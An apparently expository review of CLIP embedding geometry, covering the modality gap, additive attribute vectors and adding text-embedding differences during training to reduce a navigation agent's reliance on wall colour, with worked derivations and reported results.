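The expression in square brackets is a text difference, the embedding of one description minus that of another. The factor $\alpha$ allows the two changes to differ in length. If the assumption holds, adding the text difference to the embedding of a blue bedroom imitates repainting it red, and removing the part of the embedding that lies along the text difference hides the colour. Neither operation needs a picture of a red bedroom. If the two changes point in very different directions, the same operations alter something other than wall colour.

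The idea comes from image editing. StyleCLIP (2021) let people edit pictures made by StyleGAN, an image generator, by describing the change they wanted. One of StyleCLIP's three techniques searched the generator's internal space for a direction that matched a text prompt, but users had to tune two settings by hand for each prompt (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, *DeltaSpace*, 2023). StyleGAN-NADA (2021) retrained the generator so that the embeddings of its pictures moved parallel to the difference between two text embeddings, such as "sketch" minus "photo".

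### The modality gap and why it cancels

CLIP's training makes an image more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but the two embeddings still end up far apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. They called the offset between these two kinds of input the modality gap and defined it as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. For 5,000 pairs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, its length was 0.82, which is large given that two perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.3 between two images or two captions, but about zero between images and captions.

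A gap of this size would not matter to text differences if it were the same for every pair. Suppose that each image embedding equals its caption's embedding plus a fixed vector $g$, so that $u_i=v_i+g$. For a red bedroom and a blue one,

$$
u_{\text{red}}-u_{\text{blue}}=(v_{\text{red}}+g)-(v_{\text{blue}}+g)=v_{\text{red}}-v_{\text{blue}} .
$$

The gap drops out, and the text difference equals the image difference exactly.

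Zero-shot classification still works with a constant gap for a related reason. All embeddings have length one, so $1=\lVert v_i+g\rVert^2=1+2\,v_i\cdot g+\lVert g\rVert^2$, which gives $v_i\cdot g=-\lVert g\rVert^2/2$ for every caption. The gap therefore adds the same amount to an image's similarity with every class description, and the ranking of the classes does not change. Because $v_i\cdot g$ is the same for every caption, the difference between any two caption embeddings is perpendicular to $g$.

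### How large the errors are

Real pairs do not differ by a fixed vector. A caption such as "a bedroom with red walls" omits the furniture, the lighting and the camera angle, all of which affect the image embedding. With an error term $e_i$ for each pair, the model becomes $u_i=v_i+g+e_i$, and the difference between two images is

$$
u_{\text{red}}-u_{\text{blue}}=(v_{\text{red}}-v_{\text{blue}})+(e_{\text{red}}-e_{\text{blue}}) .
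$$

The constant gap still cancels, but the errors remain. The smaller these errors are compared with the colour signal, the better the text difference works as a guide.

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, measured how constant the gap is by comparing individual gaps with the mean gap. They did this for single image-caption pairs and for whole classes, averaging all images and all texts of a class before subtracting. The first two columns of figures below are their averages. The last two are approximate values derived from the first two by trigonometry.

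| Gap | Length | Cosine with mean gap | Part along the mean | Part off the mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single pair, MS-COCO | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Class average, MS-COCO | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Class average, ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The part along the mean agrees with the 0.82 in *Mind the Gap*. For a single pair, the error vector has about the same length as the constant part of the gap. Averaging over a class removes much of this error on MS-COCO, whose captions were written by people. More of the error remains on ImageNet, where the texts were class names inserted into 80 standard sentences.

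Errors of this size can be larger than a colour signal. Suppose that two captions differing only in a colour word have a cosine of 0.9, so their difference has length 0.45. If the errors of two unrelated photographs are independent and each has length 0.84, their difference has length 1.19, more than two and a half times the signal. The cosine between the text difference and the image difference would then be only about 0.35. That is far above the value for random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but most of the change between the two photographs would be unrelated to the text difference.

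Averaging reduces errors that are unrelated to colour. With 100 red and 100 blue bedrooms, the error in the difference between the two averages would shrink to about 0.12 and the cosine would rise to 0.97. But averaging would not remove any error shared by all the red bedrooms. The class averages on MS-COCO still have an error of about 0.30 each, so the difference between two classes could have an error of about 0.42, almost as long as the invented colour signal. The MS-COCO figures are for object classes, so the error shared by all pictures of one wall colour could be larger or smaller.

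Unrelated photographs are also a harder test than most methods face. When someone repaints the walls in a single photograph, the furniture and camera angle contribute almost equally to both errors, so their contributions largely cancel. The remaining error is the mismatch between how CLIP encodes the change of colour and how it encodes the change of words. An error of 0.84 for a typical unrelated pair therefore doesn't show that a text difference fails to approximate the effect of repainting.

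### Classifiers that accept images or text

A classifier can treat images and text alike even if their embeddings differ a great deal, as long as its weights ignore the directions in which they differ. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens for a linear classifier under three conditions:

- the gap $g$ is the same for every pair;
- image embeddings vary only in directions perpendicular to $g$;
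- the average image embedding is zero once the part along $g$ is removed.

Let $W$ be the classifier's weights and $\ell_c$ the target for class $c$, shifted so that the targets average zero. The classifier minimises the squared error between $Wu$ and $\ell_c$ plus a penalty on large weights. By the second condition, every image embedding has the form $u=u_\perp+\tau g$, where $\tau$ is the same for all images. The expected squared error then splits in two:

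$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wu-\ell_c\rVert^2=\tau^2\lVert Wg\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wu_\perp-\ell_c\rVert^2 .
$$

The cross term vanishes because both $u_\perp$ and $\ell_c$ average to zero. The first term depends only on the weights along $g$, and the second only on the weights in the other directions. Training can therefore reduce the first term to zero without changing the second, and the penalty on large weights also favors zero weights along $g$. Then $Wg=0$, so $Wu=W(v+g)=Wv$, which means the classifier gives an image and its caption the same output. Intuitively, a coordinate that never changes can't help distinguish classes, so the classifier learns to give it no weight.

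Zhang and colleagues consider all three conditions met in practice, but their figures support the second better than the third. The cosine between the mean gap and an image's deviation from the average image is typically within 0.06 of zero, close to what random directions would give in 512 dimensions. For the third condition, they report that the coordinates of the remaining average have a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 512 coordinates, that gives a vector of length about 0.45, which is not small compared with embeddings of length one. Subtracting the average image embedding from all images, and the average text embedding from all texts, makes the third condition hold.

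To test transfer, they trained classifiers on image embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object in MS-COCO, then ran them on caption embeddings. They also trained classifiers on caption embeddings and ran them on image embeddings. The table shows the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each object and averages over objects. An untrained classifier scored about 4%.

| Classifier | Trained on | Same modality | Other modality | Other modality, averages subtracted |
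|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | Images | 67.9% | 54.3% | 61.7% |
| Small neural network | Images | 71.6% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Linear | Captions | 66.3% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| Small neural network | Captions | 68.3% | 59.3% | 61.7% |

Transfer works far better than chance but loses 9 to 18 points before the averages are subtracted. Subtracting them helped in three of the four cases, which fits the doubt about the third condition. Some loss is inevitable because captions leave out objects that the photographs show. Zhang and colleagues report that the linear classifier trained on images gave the same answer for an image and its caption in 96.4% of cases. Even an untrained classifier reached 86.4%, though, because most objects are absent from most pictures.

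Transfer was much more lopsided on ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on images was 70.9% accurate on images and 85.2% accurate on sentences, all of which contain the class name. A classifier trained on the sentences was 99.7% accurate on sentences and 49.5% accurate on images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the sentences, which is a problem for any method that trains or repairs a classifier with text alone.

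The same study offers indirect evidence about background and colour. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on biased image sets and used sentences to predict where the classifiers would fail. One set was Waterbirds, in which the type of bird is correlated with the background, and the other contained only orange triangles and green squares.

| Test group | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
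|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

Changing the background in a sentence affected the bird classifier much as changing it in a picture did. Adding "ocean" to a sentence raised the predicted probability of a waterbird by 0.31 on average. Tests with sentences also revealed the colour shortcut for orange and green, but understated it. For pink and red, which were absent from the training images, these tests predicted frequent errors that hardly ever occurred. Wording also mattered. Across all combinations of bird and place, the correlation between text and image results was 0.44 with one plain sentence per combination and 0.68 with several more fluent sentences and a score based on probabilities.

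These results concern only the directions that a particular classifier uses. A text difference and an image difference can have the same effect on that classifier's score while pointing in quite different directions overall.

### How attributes combine

For a text difference to be useful beyond one sentence, "red" minus "blue" must mean much the same for walls, cars and curtains. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call a set of embeddings decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per attribute:

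$$
v_{(\text{red},\,\text{wall})}=v_0+v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{wall}} .
$$

If the embeddings are decomposable, subtracting "blue wall" from "red wall" leaves $v_{\text{red}}-v_{\text{blue}}$, and subtracting "blue car" from "red car" leaves the same vector. Conversely, if differences never depend on the parts that two descriptions share, the embeddings are decomposable.

CLIP's training loss gives a reason to expect this structure. The loss treats similarity scores as log probabilities, up to scaling and a constant, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying probabilities. From this, Trager and colleagues derive that text embeddings are decomposable exactly when the model treats the attributes as independent given the image, provided that the image embeddings span the whole space. In a picture of a single red car, the colour and the object are independent in this sense because, given the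 picture, knowing that a caption contains "red" does not help in guessing "car".

The independence breaks down when a picture contains several objects. Write $s(\text{red},\text{cube})$ for the similarity between an image and "a red cube". If the text embeddings are exactly decomposable, then for every image

$$
s(\text{red},\text{cube})+s(\text{blue},\text{sphere})=s(\text{blue},\text{cube})+s(\text{red},\text{sphere}) .
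$$

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere then can't match both "red cube" and "blue sphere" better than it matches both "blue cube" and "red sphere". So the property that lets one colour difference work for many objects also prevents CLIP from tying a colour to its object. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues more generally that no space of this kind can have every property that common vision-and-language tasks require if comparisons use only cosine similarity.

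Trager and colleagues tested how well the sum of an adjective vector and an object vector approximates CLIP's text embedding of a caption that combines the two words. For MIT-States, which pairs 115 adjectives with 245 objects, the average squared distance between an embedding and the best such sum was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between the embeddings of two captions. For a set of shoe descriptions, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. The sum is therefore a fair approximation, but its errors are sizeable.

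Part of the structure comes from repeated words. Captions that share the word "red" share part of the encoder's input, which pushes their embeddings together whatever the encoder has learned. With an untrained text encoder, the corresponding figures for MIT-States were 0.04 and 0.10, so those embeddings were also partly additive. Words with no text in common, such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", or capitals and their countries, provide better evidence. In plots of these, the additive pattern appeared only with the trained encoder.

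Trager and colleagues compute a vector for a colour by averaging the embeddings of many captions that contain the colour word and subtracting the overall average. This usually represents the colour better than the embedding of the word alone. When they gave the phrase "a photo of a green house" to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes CLIP text embeddings as input, they got greenhouses, but replacing "green" with its average over several objects produced houses painted green. Averaging over many phrases would likewise give a better direction for wall colour than relying on one pair.

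Additive vectors also work in classification. On MIT-States, 360 vectors, one for each adjective and each object, identified the correct pair in 11.5% of images, compared with 7.7% for embeddings of all 28,175 full captions. On the shoes, they did slightly worse than full captions (10.8% compared with 12.4%). The approximation is weaker for idioms such as "cold shoulder". In image generation, adding a vector for "on the beach" worked, but adding one for "underwater" or "in a volcano" did not, so backgrounds that strongly affect an object's appearance may be harder to add than colours. *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* (2024) found that further training improved such arithmetic on CLIP's text embeddings.

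### Disputes about the gap and uneven geometry

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues trace it to the state of the encoders before training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone; the average cosine similarity between two embeddings from a ResNet with random weights was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so a model with two encoders starts with a gap, which the contrastive loss then preserves.

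Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed this initial gap to see whether training would create one. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, used pairs of identical images, and shifted one encoder's embeddings so that both sets began in the same place. They then trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. Before training, a linear classifier did no better than chance at identifying which encoder had produced an embedding, but after training it was always right. The contrastive loss can therefore separate the two sets even when they share a modality and a starting position. But the centres of the two sets were only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.66 for a CLIP model that the same team fine-tuned in the usual way with 128 dimensions, so starting positions may still explain much of the gap in ordinary CLIP.

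The derivation above works whatever causes the offset between images and text, but it needs that offset to be constant. Other evidence shows that the two differ by more than an offset. For example, Koishigarina and colleagues used a linear map to help CLIP tell correct captions from swapped ones. If the modalities differed only by a constant shift, the difference between the two captions' embeddings would already match the image difference, and no map would be needed. The SpLiCE study reports that subtracting each modality's average brings the average cosine between images and text to about zero, the same as within each modality, and describes them as aligned. But subtracting averages produces that result almost by construction, so it doesn't show that images and text vary in the same directions.

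Two studies from 2026 also report that directions in the space differ greatly. In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a few directions with very high variance distort the angles between embeddings. They rescale the space so that every direction has the same variance, then describe the embeddings as a mixture of clusters, which also lets them score how typical an embedding is. Uneven variance complicates the shared-direction assumption, because the cosine between a text difference and an image difference may mostly reflect those few directions, even if they have nothing to do with colour. If images form distinct clusters, a colour direction that works for bedrooms may work less well for fruit.

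In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) identified the directions in which both images and text vary least and classed them as noise. They found 164 such directions among the 768 dimensions of CLIP ViT-L/14, but only 14 among the 512 of ViT-B/32. Deleting the 164 lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 91.2% to 91.1%, while deleting 164 random directions lowered it to 89.3%.

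Calling these directions "noise" may be too strong, because recognising ImageNet classes does not test whether they hold details of colour or background. They vary so little that they can add little to the length of an ordinary text difference, but they could cause more trouble after a rescaling like the one Yu, Liu and colleagues use, which stretches low-variance directions the most.

### Tests that combine text and image differences

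Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing the shared-direction assumption. They trained a network to turn the difference between two image embeddings into a StyleGAN edit, then gave it differences between text embeddings. The edits followed the descriptions, including changes to people's hair colour and cats' fur. As a control, they trained a version on image embeddings rather than differences and gave it text embeddings. This version turned every face into an average face with the requested attribute, and the similarity between a person's identity before and after editing was 0.29, compared with 0.90 for the version trained on differences. *DeltaEdit* (2023), an earlier report of the method, attributes the control's failure to the modality gap.

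In this comparison, differences between embeddings carry over from images to text much better than the embeddings themselves do. Lyu and colleagues also state that matching differences have high cosine similarity, but their evidence is two-dimensional plots and the quality of the edits. Good edits are weaker evidence than they appear, because StyleGAN produces plausible faces even from an imprecise direction, and the method can discard changes barely relevant to the text.

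Trager and colleagues did the reverse, adding an image difference to a text embedding. They wanted to find a photograph of a particular garment, given a sentence such as "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch" and five example pictures of the garment. They subtracted the average embedding of all shirts from the average embedding of the examples, then added the result to the sentence's embedding. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the right photograph always comes first, rose from 17.6% with the sentence alone to 37.0%. Without subtracting the average shirt, it rose only to 22.1%, as one would expect if the subtraction removes the offset between images and text.

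Fahim and colleagues used SIMAT, which tests whether the image nearest to an image embedding shows the requested change after a text difference is added to that embedding. CLIP fine-tuned with its ordinary loss scored 36.0. Versions fine-tuned with extra loss terms that spread the embeddings out and bring matching pairs closer scored up to 42.5 and had a much smaller gap between image and text embeddings. A constant gap cancels when one text embedding is subtracted from another, so the gain probably comes from better agreement between individual pairs or from the wider spread.

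None of these studies reports the angle between text and image differences for colour or background. Researchers could measure it using composited pairs of pictures. The angle for each pair would matter as well as the average, because a text difference that matches the average change well could still match the change in a single image poorly.

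## Adding text differences to image features during training

Adding a text difference to image embeddings at random during training makes a feature such as wall colour an unreliable clue, even if every bedroom in the training images is green. Hoftijzer and colleagues tried this on an agent that searches simulated houses for objects. The agent became about twice as successful when the target's room had an unexpected wall colour, and somewhat less successful in houses with the same wall colours as in training. The experiment did not test random changes of the same size, so it is less certain that the words produced the gain.

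### The coloured-wall houses

The houses come from ProcTHOR-10k, a collection of 10,000 computer-generated homes with editable objects and surfaces. Hoftijzer and colleagues chose houses with one kitchen, one bedroom and one living room, and picked three target objects for each room, such as a fridge, a kettle and an apple for the kitchen. They gave all objects of the same type the same appearance and removed duplicate targets, windows and wall decorations, so that only wall colour would differ between test conditions. In the 20 training houses, the walls were red in kitchens, green in bedrooms and blue in living rooms.

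The agent receives the name of an object and a camera image, and can move ahead, turn left or right, tilt the camera up or down, or declare that it has finished. It succeeds if it finishes within one metre of the target, with the target in view, in at most 500 steps. It learned by trial and error from a large reward for success, smaller rewards for getting closer and a small penalty for every step. The rewards don't depend on colour, but in these houses the agent can find a bed quickly by heading for green walls.

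The team tested the agent on five new layouts, with 1,080 searches per condition. They repainted the target's room first, then one or both of the other rooms. A swap is misleading if the colour that the agent associates with the target now appears in another room, but not if it no longer appears anywhere in the house. For example, a green living room is misleading when the target is a bed.

Misleading swaps did more damage than even several changes that were not misleading, and they led to shorter searches. In one example, the agent was looking for a bed, saw the sofa in a green living room and stopped without searching the bedroom. When no room had the learned colour, it explored much more of the house before failing. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because unfamiliarity with the new colours alone would not explain why the old colour's location matters.

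### Two versions of the agent

Both versions of the agent follow EmbCLIP, a design that Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Simple but Effective*. They use a frozen CLIP ResNet-50 image encoder and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and chooses the actions. The first version removes CLIP's final layers and uses a 7 × 7 grid of features, which preserves some information about where things are in the image. This version found the target in 68% of searches in the houses with the usual colours, and repainting the target's room cut that to 30%.

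The second version gives the recurrent network CLIP's final embedding, a single vector for the whole image. Text differences can be added only to this embedding, because the grid features are not in the space that images share with text. This version started lower, at 45%, and fell to 14% after the same change.

The final embedding probably contains less of the spatial detail that navigation requires than the averaged grid features do. Khandelwal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how many steps an agent could take before hitting something, and the probes scored 0.257 with the final embedding and 0.315 with the averaged grid features. The two were almost equally useful for identifying which objects were present.

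### The update and its effect on navigation

Hoftijzer and colleagues encoded three sentences, "a photo of a red wall" and the same for green and blue. Let $I$ be the embedding of the current camera image and $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ the embeddings of the sentences. At each step the recurrent network receives

$$
I' = I+\alpha\,(T_i-T_j),\qquad i\neq j,
$$

with the pair $(i,j)$ chosen at random. Three colours give six ordered pairs, so there are six possible differences. The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the team chose $\alpha=50$ by trial. They then standardised the features so that none would dominate training because of its scale. The method needs no change to the simulator or the image encoder, and it lengthened training only from 88 to 90 GPU-hours.

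Besides success, the study reports a measure of path efficiency:

$$
\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)} ,
$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if search $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ the length of the agent's route. A perfect score of 1 would require the agent to know in advance where every object is. The table gives the results for the second version of the agent.

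| Training | Success, usual colours | Success, target room repainted | Path efficiency, usual colours | Path efficiency, target room repainted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without text differences | 45% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| With text differences | 39% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The relative drop in success shrank from 69% to 23%, but this slightly overstates the benefit because the corrected agent also started from a lower success rate. Its success rate was 16 percentage points higher in houses with a repainted target room and 6 points lower in houses with the usual colours. At these rates, the method raises overall success if the target's room has an unexpected colour in more than about 27% of searches.

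Dividing path efficiency by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful routes. Without the method, this average fell from about 0.49 to 0.29 after repainting, so the uncorrected agent's few remaining successes involved long detours. With the method, it fell only from about 0.44 to 0.40.

These figures come from a swap that repaints only the target's room. This removes the learned colour from the house, so the colour can't mislead the agent. Hoftijzer and colleagues report that the corrected agent also lost less performance as they repainted more rooms.

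The grid-feature agent, which had no correction, also reached 30% in the repainted houses, with a path efficiency of 0.13. It did far better than the corrected agent in houses with the usual colours. The experiment therefore shows that text differences help an agent built on CLIP's final embedding, but the grid-feature design would have been the better choice for these houses.

### Why random differences reduce reliance on colour

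Hoftijzer and colleagues describe the altered embedding as resembling the same room with different walls, but this fits only some of the changes. For a green bedroom, only "red minus green" and "blue minus green" subtract the room's colour. The other four differences add more green or swap two colours the room does not have.

The method also moves the image embedding much further than repainting would. If two of the colour sentences have the cosine of 0.9 assumed earlier, and image and text embeddings are equally long, adding 50 times the difference between the two sentences' embeddings moves the image embedding by about 22 times its own length. The method is more accurately described as adding strong noise along chosen directions.

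The following analysis is original and does not come from the team's papers. It replaces the agent with a linear predictor, which gives the output $w\cdot x$ for an embedding $x$ and learns by minimising the squared distance to a target $y$. Write $\delta=T_i-T_j$ for the random difference. The expected loss is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\alpha\delta)-y)^2\big]
=\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-y)^2\big]
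+2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot x-y]\;\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\delta]
+\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\delta)^2\big].
$$

The middle term is a product of two averages because the choice of $\delta$ does not depend on the image. It equals zero because every difference is as likely as its negative. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$
L(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-y)^2\big]+\frac{\alpha^2}{6}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(w\cdot(T_i-T_j)\big)^2 .
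$$

Training now penalizes any weight the predictor places along a text difference, and the penalty grows with the square of $\alpha$. In the limit of large $\alpha$, the predictor ignores these directions completely, as if a projection had deleted them. The encoder does not change, so the embedding of a green bedroom still encodes the color of its walls. The method aims for only one of the kinds of invariance defined earlier, an unchanged prediction.

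The six differences lie in a single plane, because "red minus green" plus "green minus blue" equals "red minus blue". The penalty therefore restricts the weights in only two of the embedding's 1,024 dimensions. In the other 1,022, the weights can still use features that identify furniture, but they can also depend on any effect of wall colour outside the plane.

### When the text direction is slightly wrong

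The penalty makes the weights perpendicular to the text difference rather than to the change that repainting causes in the image embedding. This works equally well only if the two directions match. A small example shows how much can go wrong if they differ.

The embedding in the earlier example has one coordinate for the room and one for the wall colour. A green bedroom is $(1,1)$ with label $+1$, and a red kitchen is $(-1,-1)$ with label $-1$. Any weights that add up to 1 fit both images perfectly. An ordinary penalty on large weights would make the two weights equal, so the predictor would give a red bedroom, at $(1,-1)$, a score of zero.

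Suppose training adds or subtracts the text difference "red wall minus green wall", multiplied by $\alpha=20$. Repainting a green room red moves its image embedding by $(0,-2)$. If the text difference is $(0,-0.1)$, it points in the same direction, and multiplying it by $\alpha$ also gives $(0,-2)$. The other two rows of the table show what happens if the phrase "red wall" also suggests a kitchen to some degree.

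| Text difference | Learned weights | Score, green bedroom | Score, red bedroom |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $(0,-0.1)$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(-0.05,-0.1)$ | $(2,-1)$ | 1 | 3 |
| $(-0.1,-0.05)$ | $(-1,2)$ | 1 | −3 |

In the first row, the predictor uses only the room. In the second, it still classifies the red bedroom correctly, but its score depends on colour. In the third, it mistakes the red bedroom for a kitchen, which is worse than the result without any correction. All three predictors classify every training image correctly, so an engineer could not detect the third predictor's problem from the training data.

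The weights must add up to 1 and be perpendicular to the text difference. These conditions give the same weights for any positive $\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ cannot correct a poor direction. The red bedroom is still classified correctly as long as the text difference changes the colour coordinate more than the room coordinate, which means it lies less than 45 degrees from the effect of repainting. That threshold does not apply to real embeddings, where much of the mismatch between the text difference and the effect of repainting may be in directions unrelated to the room. The mismatch is most harmful where it overlaps with features the task requires.

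The linear analysis does not account for the agent's memory. The agent receives a new random difference at every step, and these differences average out over time. A recurrent network that combined 100 views of a room could reduce the noise to about a tenth and recover the wall colour. Keeping the same difference for a whole search would prevent this, but the team did not test it.

### A direct test on room recognition

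Navigation requires both recognising rooms and finding a route through them. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) tested room recognition separately in *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, an extended version of the study. They trained a small neural network to name the room from a single CLIP embedding. They took 200 images of each combination of room and wall colour in one house, then trained the network on green bedrooms, red kitchens and blue living rooms and tested it on the other six combinations.

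On test images with furniture or other objects that could identify the room, the network was right 17% of the time, about half the rate expected from guessing among three rooms. It classified 94% of green kitchens as bedrooms. On images of bare walls, floors and ceilings, it always predicted the room that had that wall colour in training. The next result shows that CLIP's embeddings contained enough information about furniture to do better, but training did not require the network to use it because colour alone identified the room in every training image.

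Adding one random text difference to each training embedding raised accuracy on the images with furniture from 17% to 50%, though the improvement was very uneven. Nothing was added to the test embeddings, so the network had become less dependent on colour.

| Test images with furniture | Correct, original embeddings | Correct, text differences added in training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kitchen, green walls | 6% | 23% |
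| Living room, green walls | 14% | 53% |
| Bedroom, red walls | 15% | 46% |
| Living room, red walls | 39% | 87% |
| Kitchen, blue walls | 30% | 65% |
| Bedroom, blue walls | 6% | 35% |

Accuracy rose for every combination, but the network still classified 77% of green kitchens as bedrooms, and its average accuracy of 50% is far too low for reliable room recognition. The test is easier than navigation in one respect, because the training and test images show the same furniture in the same house.

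Ideally, the network would guess each room equally often when shown bare walls. Hoftijzer and colleagues measured the distance from that ideal on a scale from 0 to 0.44 and found that the correction reduced it only from 0.44 to 0.37. This measure can understate progress, however, because a network that ignored colour and always answered "kitchen" would also score 0.44. The corrected network came close to doing this for two of the colours, calling all bare red rooms and nearly all bare blue rooms kitchens. The link between blue walls and living rooms had therefore almost disappeared.

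### How much of the gain comes from the text?

The test of the navigation agent favoured the method in two ways. The three sentences named exactly the colours in the test houses, so the results do not show how the agent would cope with walls of an unnamed colour, such as yellow. Hoftijzer and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for this dataset and bias. Someone who suspected a bias but had no images that were exceptions to it would have little basis for choosing between $\alpha=5$ and $\alpha=50$.

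More importantly, neither paper compares text differences with random directions of the same size. Strong noise of any kind could make the agent memorise fewer details of its 20 training houses and explore more. *Seeing is Believing?* (2024), a study of agents that follow written directions using CLIP features, starts from the hypothesis that controlled visual interference can itself improve navigation.

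For a linear predictor, the expected effect of such a control is clear. If $\delta$ has length $s$ and is equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions, the penalty becomes

$$
\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\delta)^2\big]=\frac{\alpha^2s^2}{d}\,\lVert w\rVert^2 ,
$$

which is an ordinary penalty on large weights and does not single out colour. In the two-coordinate example, it leaves the red bedroom at a score of zero. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect text differences to do better than random noise, but the real agent is not linear and learns by trial and error. A useful control would replace the three sentence embeddings with three random vectors, keeping the lengths of their differences the same. Sentences about something irrelevant, such as the colour of a car, would make a second.

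There were too many searches for luck in individual ones to explain the difference between 14% and 30%. Repeating the training could produce more variation, since reinforcement learning often gives different results from different random starts. The papers don't report a range across training runs.

Hoftijzer and colleagues concede that the simpler method of randomising colours may well correct a wall-colour bias if the simulator is easy to modify. ProcTHOR is easy to modify, and repainting its training houses at random would break the link between room and colour, but the team did not compare this with their text method. They argue that text is more useful for simulators built from scans of real homes, where repainting is difficult, and that editing individual frames with an image generator is slow and error-prone.

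Colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours in an image, is a simple alternative that changes neither the simulator nor the embeddings. *ZSON* (2022) uses it when training navigation agents to reach goals described by CLIP embeddings. It is less specific than a sentence about walls because it also alters the colours of objects, but that may not matter for an agent whose targets are recognisable by shape.

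Hoftijzer and colleagues expect language to be most useful for biases that are hard to randomise, such as pillows that always lie on beds, but they leave this to future work. It may be difficult because of the additive structure of CLIP's text embeddings. If the embedding of a description is roughly the sum of its parts, then "a pillow on a sofa" minus "a pillow on a bed" is roughly "sofa" minus "bed". Adding noise along that direction would teach the agent to ignore the difference between sofas and beds, which it needs to recognise rooms and find two of its targets.

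### Estimating the direction from images

A text difference is unnecessary if the training images vary somewhat in the unwanted attribute. *From What to How* describes an example that used a version of CLIP adapted to photographs of skin to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. A linear classifier trained on the model's embeddings had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers increased the red in the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

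To find the direction for redness, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings into many components that people can often interpret. One component responded strongly to red tones. The researchers took images of lesions other than melanoma and subtracted the average embedding of those with a weak response from the average of those with a strong one. Calling the result $u$, they trained a new classifier on embeddings altered by

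$$
x'=x+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u ,
$$

where $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\alpha=0.5$. Each embedding therefore moved by up to a quarter of $u$ in either direction. Extra red now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, with standard errors of about 2 points. Larger values of $\alpha$ reduced the effect further.

The penalty analysis also applies here, but only approximately, because the classifier does not minimise squared error. The random factor averages to zero, so training discourages weight along $u$. Since $u$ is a difference between image embeddings, the researchers did not have to assume that a change in wording matches a change in the picture. Both groups of images also had the same label, which kept the difference between melanoma and other lesions from affecting $u$.

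The direction cannot be measured from images of the coloured-wall houses, because they include no red or blue bedroom to compare with the green ones. Text has its clearest advantage when the training images lack a combination in this way. When even a modest number of varied images exists, a direction measured from them is probably safer. The melanoma experiment does not prove this, because it did not include text differences or random directions.

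It also shows that an attribute may be only partly spurious. After the correction, the red component became a sign of melanoma. The researchers note that this would be medically valid if the component responded to redness in the lesion, not in the surrounding skin or the lighting. A direction for "red" does not separate these cases, so a stronger correction could discard evidence that a doctor would use.

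### Varying images or instructions in robot training

Other robot studies pursue the same goal by changing the camera images without changing the correct action. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, describes GenAug, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to alter object textures, insert distracting items and replace backgrounds. *InfiNoVA* (2026) reconstructs each recorded demonstration in three dimensions and renders it from new camera positions. Such methods require more computation than adding a vector, but an engineer can check by eye whether the altered images show the intended change.

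In *Flex*, Chahine, Quach and colleagues (2024) built a drone controller on frozen features from models that combine images and text. They varied the commands and target objects in the training data but did not alter the image features. Drones trained only to fly to a red ball did so whenever one was present, whatever the command. Training with both a red and a blue ball gave much better results, so a single added contrast can make an agent respond to its instructions.

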